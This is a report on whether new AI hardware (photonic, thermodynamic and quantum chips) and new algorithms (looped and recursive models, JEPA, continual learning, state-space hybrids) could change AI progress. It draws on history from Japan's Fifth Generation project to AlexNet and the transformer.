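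heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently* covers two photonic processors that appeared in *Nature* in 2025, and notes that earlier ones had managed only simple demonstrations. One of them came from the American company Lightmatter. According to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, it ran standard networks without modification, including BERT, a language model from 2018, an image classifier, and a program that plays Atari games. Its accuracy came close to that of 32-bit digital computing.

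Lightmatter's photonic processor does 65.5 trillion operations a second on about 80 watts, or 1.2 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation. That is about four times as much energy as a GB300 uses for an 8-bit operation at peak speed, although the number formats differ. Lightmatter has shown that light can do the calculations accurately, but not yet that it saves energy compared with the best GPUs. Photonic chips generally use much of their energy to convert signals between light and electricity. Lightmatter's engineers also had to stabilize about a million optical components, because their behavior changes with temperature.

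Microsoft's analog optical computer goes further in avoiding conversions. Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues (2025), in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, describe a loop in which light does the multiplication and analog electronics do the rest. Each pass around the loop takes about 20 nanoseconds, and the machine converts the signal to digital form only once it stops changing. Repetition also helps against noise, since each pass pulls the signal back toward the same answer.

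The machine has 16 tiny lights and 16 detectors, which gives it 256 weights, or 4,096 if it runs 16 small networks one after another. It classified small images of handwritten digits and clothing slightly more accurately than comparable simple networks. But for the 256-weight version, a digital computer first had to reduce each image from 784 numbers to 16, a step that used about 12,500 additional weights.

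Kalinin and colleagues project that a full-sized machine, which nobody has built yet, could do 500 trillion operations per joule, while the latest GPUs do up to 4.5 trillion. Ho and colleagues estimate that ordinary digital chips could reach at most about 200 times the efficiency of an H100, which is close to the efficiency projected for the full-sized machine. If both estimates are right, digital chips could eventually reach about the same efficiency without using light.

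Photonic processors should benefit from being larger. Multiplying N inputs by an N × N grid of weights takes N² multiplications but only about 2N conversions, or one conversion for every N/2 multiplications. That is 8 multiplications per conversion for a grid 16 wide and 1,000 for a grid 2,000 wide. Large machines may therefore perform better than small prototypes suggest, but they are hard to build. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a processor that fits in a standard server rack and works with common AI software, but has only nine inputs and three outputs.

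No practical optical memory exists either. Patel and Singh point out that a large language model's weights would have to stay in electronic memory, so even a perfect optical multiplier would have to wait for data. Lightmatter agrees that efficiency would be limited even if calculation took almost no energy.

### Thermodynamic chips

Some AI programs need many random numbers. An image generator, for example, starts from random noise and refines it, and can produce a different picture each time. Digital chips suppress the natural electrical noise in their transistors, so they must spend energy calculating numbers that look random. A thermodynamic, or probabilistic, chip uses the electrical noise directly as its source of randomness.

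Its basic element is a probabilistic bit, which keeps flipping between 0 and 1. The chance of finding it at 1 is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where z is a weighted sum of the signals from neighboring bits. If z is 0, the chance is 50%, and if z is 2, it is 88%. When many connected bits influence one another in this way, the whole network visits some patterns more often than others. Training adjusts the weights so that the common patterns resemble the training data. Each bit communicates only with bits nearby, so data doesn't have to travel far.

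In October 2025 the startup Extropic published a design that makes such bits from ordinary transistors. It estimated that a chip built this way could match a GPU at generating small black-and-white images of clothing while using about 10,000 times less energy. Extropic simulated the image-generating network on conventional computers and calculated the energy use from a model of the proposed chip.

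The estimate may be right for that task, but programs that generate text spend most of their energy computing the probability of each possible next token and very little on choosing one at random. To benefit much from such a chip, developers would have to replace the transformer with a model that computes mostly by random sampling. Extropic has not shown that such a model can match a large transformer.

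### Quantum computers

Quantum computers are meant to reduce the number of steps a calculation takes, rather than the energy each step uses. Their basic element, the qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1. A full description of n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 qubits, but measuring them gives only n ordinary bits, chosen at random with probabilities that those numbers determine. An algorithm has to make wrong answers cancel out, and researchers know how to do this only for some kinds of problem.

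Quantum computers offer a modest speed-up for finding one item in an unsorted list. To find one item in a million, an ordinary computer has to check half a million on average, while a quantum computer needs about 800 steps. The advantage grows faster only on problems with special structure. A conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis makes this precise for algorithms that look up parts of their input. It roughly implies that on most inputs an ordinary computer can approximate the quantum result with only polynomially more lookups. Genewein and colleagues list a computer-checked proof of the conjecture among the results AI produced in 2026.

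Researchers have proved that quantum computers have exponential advantages on a few learning problems. The clearest advantages are in learning about quantum systems themselves. In 2022 a team led by Hsin-Yuan Huang proved that a learner that can store quantum states and process several together needs exponentially fewer experiments to discover certain properties of a system. The team demonstrated the effect with up to 40 qubits on a Google processor. In 2021 Yunchao Liu and colleagues constructed a problem of sorting data into two classes that a quantum computer can learn quickly. An ordinary computer can do little better than guess, provided a well-known problem in cryptography is as hard as people believe. Neither proof covers learning from ordinary text or images.

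Some supposed advantages of quantum computers have disappeared. In 2018 Ewin Tang found an algorithm for recommending products on ordinary computers that removed the exponential advantage of a well-known quantum algorithm. Quantum programs that learn from text would also have to load the text, which takes at least a trillion steps for a trillion words unless a small sample is enough.

Google reported one of the strongest recent results in October 2025. Its Willow chip used 65 qubits to calculate how a disturbance spreads through a quantum system, about 13,000 times as fast as Google estimated a leading supercomputer could. Chemists and materials scientists may find such calculations useful. An AI could use a quantum computer for them, as it uses other tools now, but its general reasoning would still run on other hardware.

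Quantum machines have yet to do as well as Kalinin and colleagues' optical computer on practical optimization problems. One such problem is deciding which trades in a batch a clearing house should complete so that as many as possible go through. On eight-variable versions of this problem, the optical computer found the best answer every time, while quantum hardware had succeeded 40% to 60% of the time in earlier tests.

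| Hardware | Task and size | Compared with | Kind of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, 24 chips | Generating text, 370 million weights | Small GPU | Measured, without first and last layers | Half the energy, 2.7 times the speed |
| Analog gain cells | Attention in GPT-2, 124 million weights | H100 | Simulated | 70,000 times less energy for attention |
| Lightmatter's processor | BERT, image networks, Atari games | 32-bit digital computing | Measured | Similar accuracy |
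| Microsoft's optical computer | Small images, up to 4,096 weights | Latest GPUs | Accuracy measured, efficiency projected | Over 100 times more operations per joule |
| Extropic's design | Small black-and-white images | GPU | Simulated | About 10,000 times less energy |
| Google's Willow | Simulating a quantum system, 65 qubits | Supercomputer | Measured, against an estimate | About 13,000 times faster |

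### What a partial saving is worth

The largest gains in the table apply to only part of what an AI system does. If a new chip reduces a fraction f of a system's energy use by a factor of s, the system still uses

(1 − f) + f/s

of the original energy. Suppose a chip makes 90% of the energy use a thousand times cheaper. The remaining 10% doesn't change, and the 90% shrinks to 0.09%, so the system still uses 10.09% of the original energy. The total falls only about tenfold. Making the chip a million times better instead of a thousand would hardly help.

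The value of the 70,000-fold energy saving on attention therefore depends on attention's share of total energy use. Patel and Singh calculate that the 70 billion weights of the model Llama 3 70B take up 140 gigabytes. The keys and values for one user take up 1.3 gigabytes after 4,000 tokens, and would take up 42.9 gigabytes after 128,000. As a rough guide, suppose energy use is proportional to the data the chip fetches. If attention used no energy, the total for one user would fall by about 1% at 4,000 tokens and 23% at 128,000. If the system served 32 users together, each with 128,000 tokens, they could share the weights but not the keys and values, and the total would fall about elevenfold. The circuit could be very valuable for long texts and many users, but would make little difference to short conversations.

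Cutting a chip's energy use may also save little money. By Ho and colleagues' figures, buying an H100 costs about ten times as much as powering it for five years. A chip that used no electricity but cost the same to buy would lower the combined cost by only 9%. It would be more useful to a company that has money for chips but can't get enough electricity to run them.

Conventional systems keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms together reduce the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold saving from new hardware equals about 20 months of ordinary progress, and a hundredfold saving equals a little over three years.

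### Cheaper computation or new abilities

None of these results shows a machine with a cognitive ability that GPUs can't provide. The language models on Loihi 2 and in the gain-cell simulations did about as well as their conventional versions or slightly worse. The developers trained the models on conventional digital chips, so the new hardware would lower the cost of running models more than the cost of training them. Training and running are less distinct than they used to be, because reinforcement learning uses a great deal of computation to run the model as it generates attempts at each task.

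Two features of this hardware could eventually lead to something new. Loihi 2 can change its weights on the chip, where memory and arithmetic are already together, which might make continual learning more efficient. But the chip doesn't determine which weights should change, and Abreu and colleagues kept their model's weights fixed. Microsoft's optical computer suits networks that repeat the same calculation until the answer settles. People are discouraged from using these networks because they take about nine times as long as simpler ones on a digital computer, but Kalinin and colleagues found that they handled unfamiliar data better. If that holds for large models, hardware that runs such networks efficiently could make them practical, even though a GPU could run them too.

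Cheaper computation is enough if existing methods can do a task but cost too much. Genewein and colleagues imagine that anyone could launch AI runs like those that produced the 2026 proof about fluid flow for a few dollars. But if AGI needs a method nobody has found, a new chip would make the search for it cheaper only if the method suited the chip.

### From the laboratory to the factory

Extropic planned to offer a larger chip, the Z1, in 2026. Qualcomm has announced the AI250, a digital AI chip that puts computation close to memory, for 2027. IBM aims to complete Starling, a quantum computer that corrects its own errors, in 2029. It would have 200 reliable qubits and could run programs of 100 million operations. A GB300 does 5 × 10¹⁵ simple operations every second, so even then a quantum computer would be useful only for problems it can solve in vastly fewer steps than a conventional chip.

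The first photonic products to reach production move data. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* reports that the company showed four racks of production hardware in 2025, all of it for optical links between chips. Nick Harris, the company's founder, writes that the problem today is connecting millions of chips. Optical links directly address the communication limits of GPU clusters, and will probably affect AI sooner than optical calculation will.

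Earlier chips usually took most of a decade to go from demonstration to wide use. The *‘AI hardware’ directory*, a reading list on gwern.net, includes papers on running neural networks on GPUs from as early as 2004. Researchers adopted GPUs widely only after a network trained on them won the ImageNet competition in 2012, even though factories were already making them for video games. Mythic began its project in 2012 and presented its analog chip in 2020. Optical networks recognized a few spoken vowels in 2017 and ran the language model BERT in 2025, but they still aren't a commercial alternative to GPUs. Google's first AI chip took only about two years to go from design to use in data centers, but it used ordinary digital circuits and was for a single customer with existing software.

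If the new chip families take eight years to go from their 2025 demonstrations to wide use, they will reach it around 2033. AI may speed up their design, but someone will still have to build factories and make the chips reliable. An AGI that arrived by 2030 would therefore very probably run on conventional digital chips. If the energy efficiency of conventional chips keeps improving at the recent rate of 40% a year, it will grow about 15-fold in eight years, which would reduce a new chip's initial hundredfold advantage to about sevenfold.

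## Controlled experiments on new algorithms

If the first AGI runs on conventional digital chips, it will differ from earlier systems mainly in its software. Researchers can test new software far sooner than new hardware. In a controlled experiment, they train two models that differ in one respect, keep the data and computation as equal as they can, and compare the results. They have used such experiments to measure how much past changes in method helped and to test most of the leading proposals for future changes.

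### What past improvements were worth

Anson Ho and colleagues statistically analyzed hundreds of published language models and estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They could not tell which changes were responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at the MIT FutureTech research group tried to find out by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

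The researchers began with ablations, which remove or replace one part of a system to see how much worse it gets. They took a small modern transformer and put back older versions of its parts one at a time, including the optimizer, which adjusts the weights during training, and the method of marking word order. They then measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same pretraining loss. Each part made less than a twofold difference, and some made almost none.

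The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, the individual gains, including the one from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, should have come to 21.7-fold, but the combined change gave only 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other papers for better data, better ways of cutting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which run only a few parts of a large network for each token. That raised the total to about 76-fold, nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

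Their explanation is that the most important improvements are scale-dependent, meaning the advantage over the old method grows with the amount of computation. An experiment on a small model therefore shows only a small part of that advantage.

### Two curves that cross

The main example is the move from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM, the standard language network before 2017, reads text one word at a time and squeezes everything it has read into a summary of fixed size. A transformer can look back at every earlier word. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at many sizes, up to about 20 million weights for LSTMs and 29 million for transformers, and fitted a curve of this form to the best results:

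loss = 1.9 + A / C^α

Here C is the training computation in FLOP, and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. For the LSTM, A is 39.7 and α is 0.067. For the transformer, A is 86.2 and α is 0.093. The transformer's larger A puts it at a disadvantage when C is small, but its larger α makes its loss fall faster as C grows. Evaluating the two formulas gives the following.

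| Training computation, in FLOP | LSTM's loss | Transformer's loss | Computation the LSTM uses, relative to a transformer with the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 8.13 | 8.50 | about half |
| 10¹³ | 7.24 | 7.23 | the same |
| 10¹⁶ | 5.26 | 4.70 | 7 times |
| 10¹⁹ | 4.02 | 3.37 | 50 times |
| 10²² | 3.23 | 2.68 | 340 times |

Only the row for 10¹⁶ lies within the range of the experiments. The other rows are extrapolated from the curves, so they illustrate the principle better than they describe real networks. A researcher who compared the two designs at 10¹² FLOP would have kept the LSTM. At 10¹³ the two would have performed equally, and few people rebuild their software without expecting an improvement.

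The same curves show how a method can outperform another in a small test but do worse in a large one, as the LSTM does here. Data filtering may be a real example. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a paper which found that removing low-quality text helps when computation is scarce, but that filtering nothing is best with enough computation.

Testing at several sizes reduces the risk of both mistakes. On these curves, the transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in computation, from about 7 at 10¹⁶ FLOP to 14 at 10¹⁷. That trend would be a good reason to pay for a larger test, whereas a single result at 10¹⁶ would show only that the transformer was better.

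### How much rests on a few changes

Gundlach and colleagues identify one other scale-dependent improvement, which required no new network. A developer with more computation can use it to train a larger model or to train on more text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended using most of it for a larger model. Under their formula, 100 times the computation meant a model about 29 times as large but only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 a DeepMind team found, with a model called Chinchilla, that both should grow at about the same rate, or roughly tenfold each for the same increase in computation. Following the earlier formula wasted little computation in small training runs and more in large ones.

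At the scale of a large 2023 training run, about 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues credit the move from LSTMs to transformers with a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction with 3.7-fold, and everything else with 2.6-fold, for a combined gain of about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms. By that measure, the first two changes, which both depend on scale, account for 88% of the total.

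The total is very uncertain because it extrapolates results from tiny models across about five more powers of ten. If the gap between the two values of α were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be as low as 485 or as high as about 36,000, although the two changes would still account for most of it. Few people have tried to tune large LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM would narrow the gap. On the other hand, Forethought points out that mixture-of-experts designs, which Gundlach and colleagues count as a fixed twofold gain, probably also improve with scale. One study estimates a sevenfold gain from these designs at 10²² FLOP, and another estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP.

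Genewein and colleagues attribute the gains in efficiency largely to many small changes that add up, rather than a few large ones. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment that favors another explanation, better training data. The researchers took one published model recipe and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of them, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best data improved efficiency 12-fold over the 2019 data, and the best recipe improved it 3.7-fold over the 2019 recipe.

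This result is more consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' findings than it may seem. The podcast's comparison starts after the introduction of the transformer, so it leaves out the largest change, and both studies find that later changes to the model gave modest gains in small runs. But Dwarkesh Podcast adds that many of those later changes mattered because they kept very large training runs from breaking down, which let developers use computation that would otherwise have been wasted. Experiments on small models can't measure that benefit. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that better data and a handful of scale-dependent changes may account for most of the measured gains.

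The transformer is an encouraging precedent for the argument about new software. It changed the basic design, ran on existing chips, and brought a larger gain than all the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested. But the gain was that large only with a great deal of computation, so a small laboratory would have had trouble seeing how good the design was.

### Small networks that solve puzzles in loops

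A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write out its intermediate reasoning as text. Recursive reasoning models remove this limit by running the same small network repeatedly on its own output, so they can perform more steps without extra weights or intermediate text.

Researchers test new algorithms mainly on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles made of colored grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a grid before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient announced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million weights and reportedly solved 41% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the older version. HRM has a slow module that plans and a fast one that works out the details, a design Sapient compared to the brain.

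ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested HRM in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM solved 32% of a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which the testers called impressive for such a small model, and 2% of the harder ARC-AGI-2. When they replaced its two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score came within about five percentage points of HRM's, even though they had not tuned the transformer, so the brain-like hierarchy contributed little. Much more of the performance came from an outer loop that feeds the model's answer back in for refinement. One round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it.

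ARC Prize also found that HRM is seriously limited because it can only solve puzzles whose examples it was trained on. When it answers, it receives only the new grid and an identification number for the puzzle, so it must have learned during training which rule goes with that number. When the testers trained it only on examples from the puzzles it would face, leaving out 560 other puzzles, it still scored 31%. HRM is therefore closer to a way of training a new solver for each set of puzzles than to a general puzzle solver.

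In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) kept the loop and dropped the hierarchy. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a single two-layer network, with 7 million weights in the version used for these puzzles. It holds the question, its current answer and working notes. In each cycle it revises the notes several times and then the answer, and it runs for up to 16 rounds of these cycles. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, more than several large language models of the time, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists *Less is More* as the winner of the 2025 paper award.

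On very hard sudoku puzzles, HRM solved 55% and TRM solved 87.4%. In her ablations, TRM's score fell to 56.5% when training took only the last step of the loop into account, as HRM's did. Doubling the number of layers also lowered TRM's score, apparently because a larger network memorized the thousand training puzzles.

Other groups have confirmed the scores but not every explanation of them. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a public copy of TRM and got 40%. The usual procedure presents each puzzle in 1,000 altered forms and takes a vote on the answer. With one attempt and no vote, the model scored 29.25%. When given the wrong puzzle identification numbers, it scored zero. It reached 38.25% after the first step of its recursion and gained only about two points from the remaining steps, so on these puzzles recursion seems to matter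 more in training than in use.

Extra steps help on sudoku. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, built a version of TRM with one set of notes instead of two. It solved 91.2% of the hard sudokus with the standard 16 rounds and 96.7% with 64. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) compared three recursive designs in six domains under the same conditions, and found that extra steps, larger networks and an explicit hierarchy each help in only some domains.

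Recursive models became famous for their results on ARC-AGI puzzles, but their progress on ARC-AGI-2 has been slow. The model by Glass and colleagues scored 8.3%, and they cite 16% for a larger rival, the Universal Reasoning Model. *ARC-AGI and Small Models* reports that leading language models have reached 70 to 80%. Recursive models trained from scratch on a thousand puzzles are a real departure from the current paradigm and use remarkably few weights, but they can't hold a conversation or take on a new kind of task.

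### Loops in language models

The same idea works in ordinary language models, where it is an evolution of the paradigm. A looped transformer sends each token through the same block of layers several times. In *Closing the Loop*, Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) trained a looped model with 1.4 billion weights on 310 billion tokens and compared it with two ordinary transformers trained on the same data. One had the same number of weights. The other had 3.9 billion and used about as much computation per token as three passes through the loop. The table shows percentage scores, with the looped model using four passes.

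| Test | Ordinary, 1.4 billion weights | Looped, 1.4 billion weights | Ordinary, 3.9 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 69.1 | 83.3 | 82.8 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 54.1 | 63.8 | 64.5 |
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 38.6 | 60.6 | 58.6 |
| Knowledge in many subjects (MMLU) | 46.5 | 56.8 | 58.2 |
| Everyday common sense (HellaSwag) | 57.3 | 59.3 | 67.9 |

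Looping made the small model about as good at reasoning as one nearly three times its size. It helped less with common sense and factual knowledge, which probably depend more on the number of weights available to store them. Looping saved memory but not computation, since the looped model took 1.4 times as much computation to train as the larger ordinary model. Marchenko and colleagues note that in most other recent studies, looped models perform worse than ordinary ones when both use the same amount of computation.

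*Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) compared a model that ran a block of 12 layers twice with one that had 24 separate layers. After training on the same 250 billion tokens, the looped model scored higher on mathematical word problems (34.3% against 29.3%) but was worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40. (Perplexity is pretraining loss on another scale, and lower is better.) Researchers usually compare models by pretraining loss. Gundlach and colleagues measure efficiency this way, so their method would count this looped model as a step backward despite its higher score on word problems.

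Several groups have now trained looped language models and reproduced the basic result. The best known, Ouro, comes in versions with up to 2.6 billion weights, and the 1.4-billion-weight version was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. That is a substantial effort, but the models are still very small compared with those of leading companies.

### World models that predict meaning instead of pixels

Yann LeCun thinks language models lack a world model, and he proposes the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, to supply one. A JEPA trained on video converts the pixels into a more abstract list of numbers, then learns to predict the numbers for a hidden part of the video. It doesn't have to predict every pixel, so it can ignore details that are unpredictable and unimportant, such as the movement of leaves in the wind.

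The best-known test at scale is V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group at Meta released in June 2025. It has 1.2 billion weights and was trained on more than a million hours of video. The researchers then trained an added part on 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm to predict what a given movement would do. To plan, the system predicts the results of many possible movements, makes the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal, and then repeats the process.

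The robot picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place in 65 to 80% of attempts, in laboratories that were new to it. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to plan each movement, while a rival world model from NVIDIA, which generates the predicted video itself, took about four minutes. These results are good evidence for the central idea, that a planner doesn't need to predict pixels. However, the tasks were short, and people had to supply pictures of the intermediate stages for the longer ones. Meta also published a test of whether viewers can spot physically impossible events in videos. People got nearly everything right, but current video models, including V-JEPA 2, did little better than chance.

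JEPA is a paradigm shift by the definition used here, because it replaces both what the model predicts and how it acts. Meta made the weights public, so other laboratories can build on them. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that develops world models. But V-JEPA 2 can't process or produce text on its own, so Meta's researchers had to connect it to an ordinary language model before it could answer questions about videos.

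### Learning after training

Developers freeze a model's weights after training partly because further training tends to damage what the model has already learned. The same weights help store many things, so changing them to add a new fact can damage old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

A 2025 experiment by Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta shows how much a model can forget when it learns something new, and how much a better method can help. They taught new facts to a language model with over a billion weights, then tested it on general questions it had been able to answer before. When they updated all the weights in the usual way, its score on the old questions fell by 89%. With LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights, it fell by 71%. Their own method gives the model a large bank of memory slots and updates only the few slots that the new facts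 use much more than other text does. With this method, the model learned the new facts just as well, and its score on the old questions fell by 11%.

Google's Nested Learning, presented the same year by Ali Behrouz and colleagues, goes further by changing the design of the network. Their model, Hope, has several levels of memory between its short-lived memory of the current text and its fixed weights. Some parts update after every short stretch of text, others much less often, and the slowest hardly at all. New information can pass gradually from the fast parts to the slow ones, somewhat as people are thought to turn recent memories into lasting ones.

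Hope, with 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of training, scored about five points higher than a transformer of the same size on a set of common-sense questions and was better at finding details in long texts. These tests measure ordinary language modeling and memory within one text. They don't test whether a model could work at a job for a year and keep what it learned, which is the ability that matters for AGI.

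Meta's method is an evolution, since the rest of the model stays a transformer. Hope is closer to a shift, because the model keeps learning after training. No outside group seems to have published a full-size replication of Hope, and nobody seems to have publicly tested either method on a model as large as those that companies sell. Such a test would also have to address problems that small experiments avoid. If a model keeps changing, checking it once before release isn't enough, and a user could teach it something false or harmful.

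### Alternatives to attention

State-space models such as Mamba reduce the computation needed to process long texts by keeping a running summary of fixed size, as an LSTM does. Unlike an LSTM, a state-space model can process all parts of a training text at once, which suits GPUs.

State-space models may fall behind transformers at scale, as LSTMs did. In 2024 a team at NVIDIA led by Roger Waleffe tested this by training models with 8 billion weights on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The pure state-space models matched or beat the transformer on many tasks, but did worse when they had to copy from the text or learn from examples in it. Given a long phone book, for instance, a transformer can look up any number, but a state-space model keeps only a summary of fixed size, which can't hold them all.

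The same team then built a hybrid with a few attention layers and many more Mamba layers. It beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points, and the team predicted that it could generate text up to eight times as fast. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported a similar result for a model with 48 billion weights, of which 3 billion are active for each token. Three of every four layers used a close relative of the state-space design. With identical training, the hybrid did better than full attention, and it cut the memory needed for keys and values by up to 75%. A 75% saving on Llama 3 70B would reduce that memory from 42.9 gigabytes to about 11 for a text of 128,000 tokens.

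Of these proposals, hybrids have been replicated most widely and built at the largest scale. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, released one with 398 billion weights in 2024. MiniMax, another Chinese company, built a hybrid with 456 billion weights that did as well as full attention on the usual tests. But it later reported that the larger model had clear weaknesses in problems that take many steps of reasoning, which became obvious only at scale. MiniMax went back to full attention for its next model.

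### Whether any of it has caught up

No published design that abandons the transformer has matched the leading models on general tasks. The successful hybrids still depend on some attention layers, and their developers train them the usual way, first to predict text and then by reinforcement learning. Companies publish little about their best models, so those models may already use some of these ideas, though as additions to the current approach.

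Nobody has tested the more radical designs at the relevant scale, so it is too early to conclude that they have failed. By a common rule of thumb, training computation is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens, or about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP for Hope. Google's language model PaLM used about 3,000 times as much in 2022. If Hope's advantage grew with scale as quickly as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did, it would be nearly ten times larger at PaLM's scale. It could just as well shrink to nothing, as the LSTM's advantage would have done.

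Only a much larger training run could show how a new design performs at scale. A company is more likely to introduce such a design one layer at a time, as the builders of hybrids have done, than to risk a whole training run on one that nobody has tried above a few billion weights.

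## What past changes of method suggest about timing

In 1982 the Japanese government began funding the Fifth Generation project to develop new computers and new AI software together, but the project never produced the AI its founders had promised. Two later changes of method succeeded. Researchers moved neural networks onto GPUs, with dramatic results in 2012, and a team at Google introduced the transformer in 2017. The time from idea to large effect differed greatly between these two.

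### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The project's founders wanted a machine that could think, talk and respond to spoken commands, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* (1989). They planned to base it on logic. Programmers would write facts and rules, such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent", and the computer would deduce what followed.

Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, reproduces computer scientist Koichi Furukawa of Keio University's account of the project. Committees met well over a hundred times over three years to choose the goals, and settled on a prototype with 1,000 processors working at once. It would make between 100 million and a billion logical inferences, or steps of deduction, a second. Researchers started with an existing logic language, Prolog, but it offered no way to run many steps at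 the same time. They replaced it with a new language, KL1, and designed hardware for it. The government spent about 8 billion yen on the first three years, 22 billion on the next four and nearly 25 billion on the last four. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, converts the total to about $417 million.

Much of the Fifth Generation project's engineering worked. The project produced five models of its parallel computer, and IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* lists one with 512 processors. *What is PIM?*, a technical summary of the machines, puts that model's speed at about 250 million reductions a second (a reduction is roughly one inference). That speed was within the target range, even though the model had half the planned number of processors. A theorem-proving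 program sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors, and later settled some open problems in algebra.

But the AI did not follow. By 1989 the project's leaders acknowledged that they had not made the advances they expected, and their director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, described the main goal as parallel processing instead of language comprehension. A June 1992 New York Times story, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the computer industry had moved in another direction and that the government was offering the software free to anyone.

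By then, the special hardware had become a handicap. *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994) explains that all the major programs ran only on the project's own machines, so the government paid for two more years of work to adapt them to ordinary computers. KL1 programs made 2 million and 3.7 million inferences a second on two standard workstations, compared with 300,000 to 600,000 reductions a second on each processor in the special machines. The units are not quite the same, but the ordinary processors were probably several times faster. A government committee judged the results valuable to academics but too far from the market's needs for companies to sell products based on them within a few years.

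The project's outside evaluators judged it more favorably. Tärnlund, in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, called the machine unique in the world and thought that designing new hardware was as justifiable as buying it. That seems fair if the project is judged as computer research. But the engineers roughly reached their speed target, and it made little difference to progress toward AGI, because nobody knew how to get general intelligence out of logical rules, however fast a machine applied them.

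### Old algorithms on chips made for games

While Japan was building logic machines, a few researchers elsewhere already had most of the neural network method that would succeed in 2012. Sara Hooker (2020), a computer scientist then at Google, traces backpropagation to 1963. This procedure calculates how to adjust each weight in a network with many layers. Other researchers reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 researchers had combined it with convolutional networks, the kind that later learned to label photographs.

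Suitable hardware for these networks took more than two decades to arrive. Ordinary processors of the time did a few complicated things one after another, whereas a neural network needs a huge number of simple multiplications that can all happen at once. Graphics chips (GPUs) suit this work because drawing a video game also takes many simple calculations. In 2012 Google used 16,000 conventional processor cores to train a network that recognized cats, and a year later another group reported doing the same task with two conventional cores and four GPUs.

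The best-known success was AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered in the 2012 ImageNet competition. Entrants had five guesses to name the main object in each photograph. AlexNet failed on 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Training took less than a week on two gaming graphics cards (GPUs) that sold for about $500 each. Dettmers credits the result to new software, one of the first programs that could run a convolutional network across several GPUs.

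The first convincing result, AlexNet, came in 2012, 23 years after the 1989 networks. Within about two more years, nearly every leading competitor was using the same approach. Hardware doesn't explain all of the 23-year wait, because early neural networks ran on GPUs eight years before AlexNet. AlexNet also learned from 1.2 million labeled photographs, and no public collection of that kind existed until 2009.

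### The transformer

The eight Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 wanted better machine translation. LSTMs read one word at a time, which leaves much of a GPU idle during training, whereas a transformer can process every word of a training text at once. The team trained its larger model on eight GPUs in three and a half days, probably for around $1,000, and the model translated English into German better than any earlier system.

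Hardly anyone outside the field noticed the transformer when it was introduced in 2017. Developers then greatly increased the size of their models. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 14,000 times as much computation as training the original transformer, a translation model. Transformers reached a mass audience when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It gained an estimated 100 million users in about two months.

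The lag for the transformer was about five years, less than a quarter of the lag for neural networks. The transformer needed no new chips or factories, and for text it needed no new labels, because it could learn from writing already on the internet.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost out in this way for decades, until researchers discovered that chips made for video games could run them efficiently. The Fifth Generation machines had special circuits for logic and would have been little use for neural networks, even if the project's researchers had wanted to try them.

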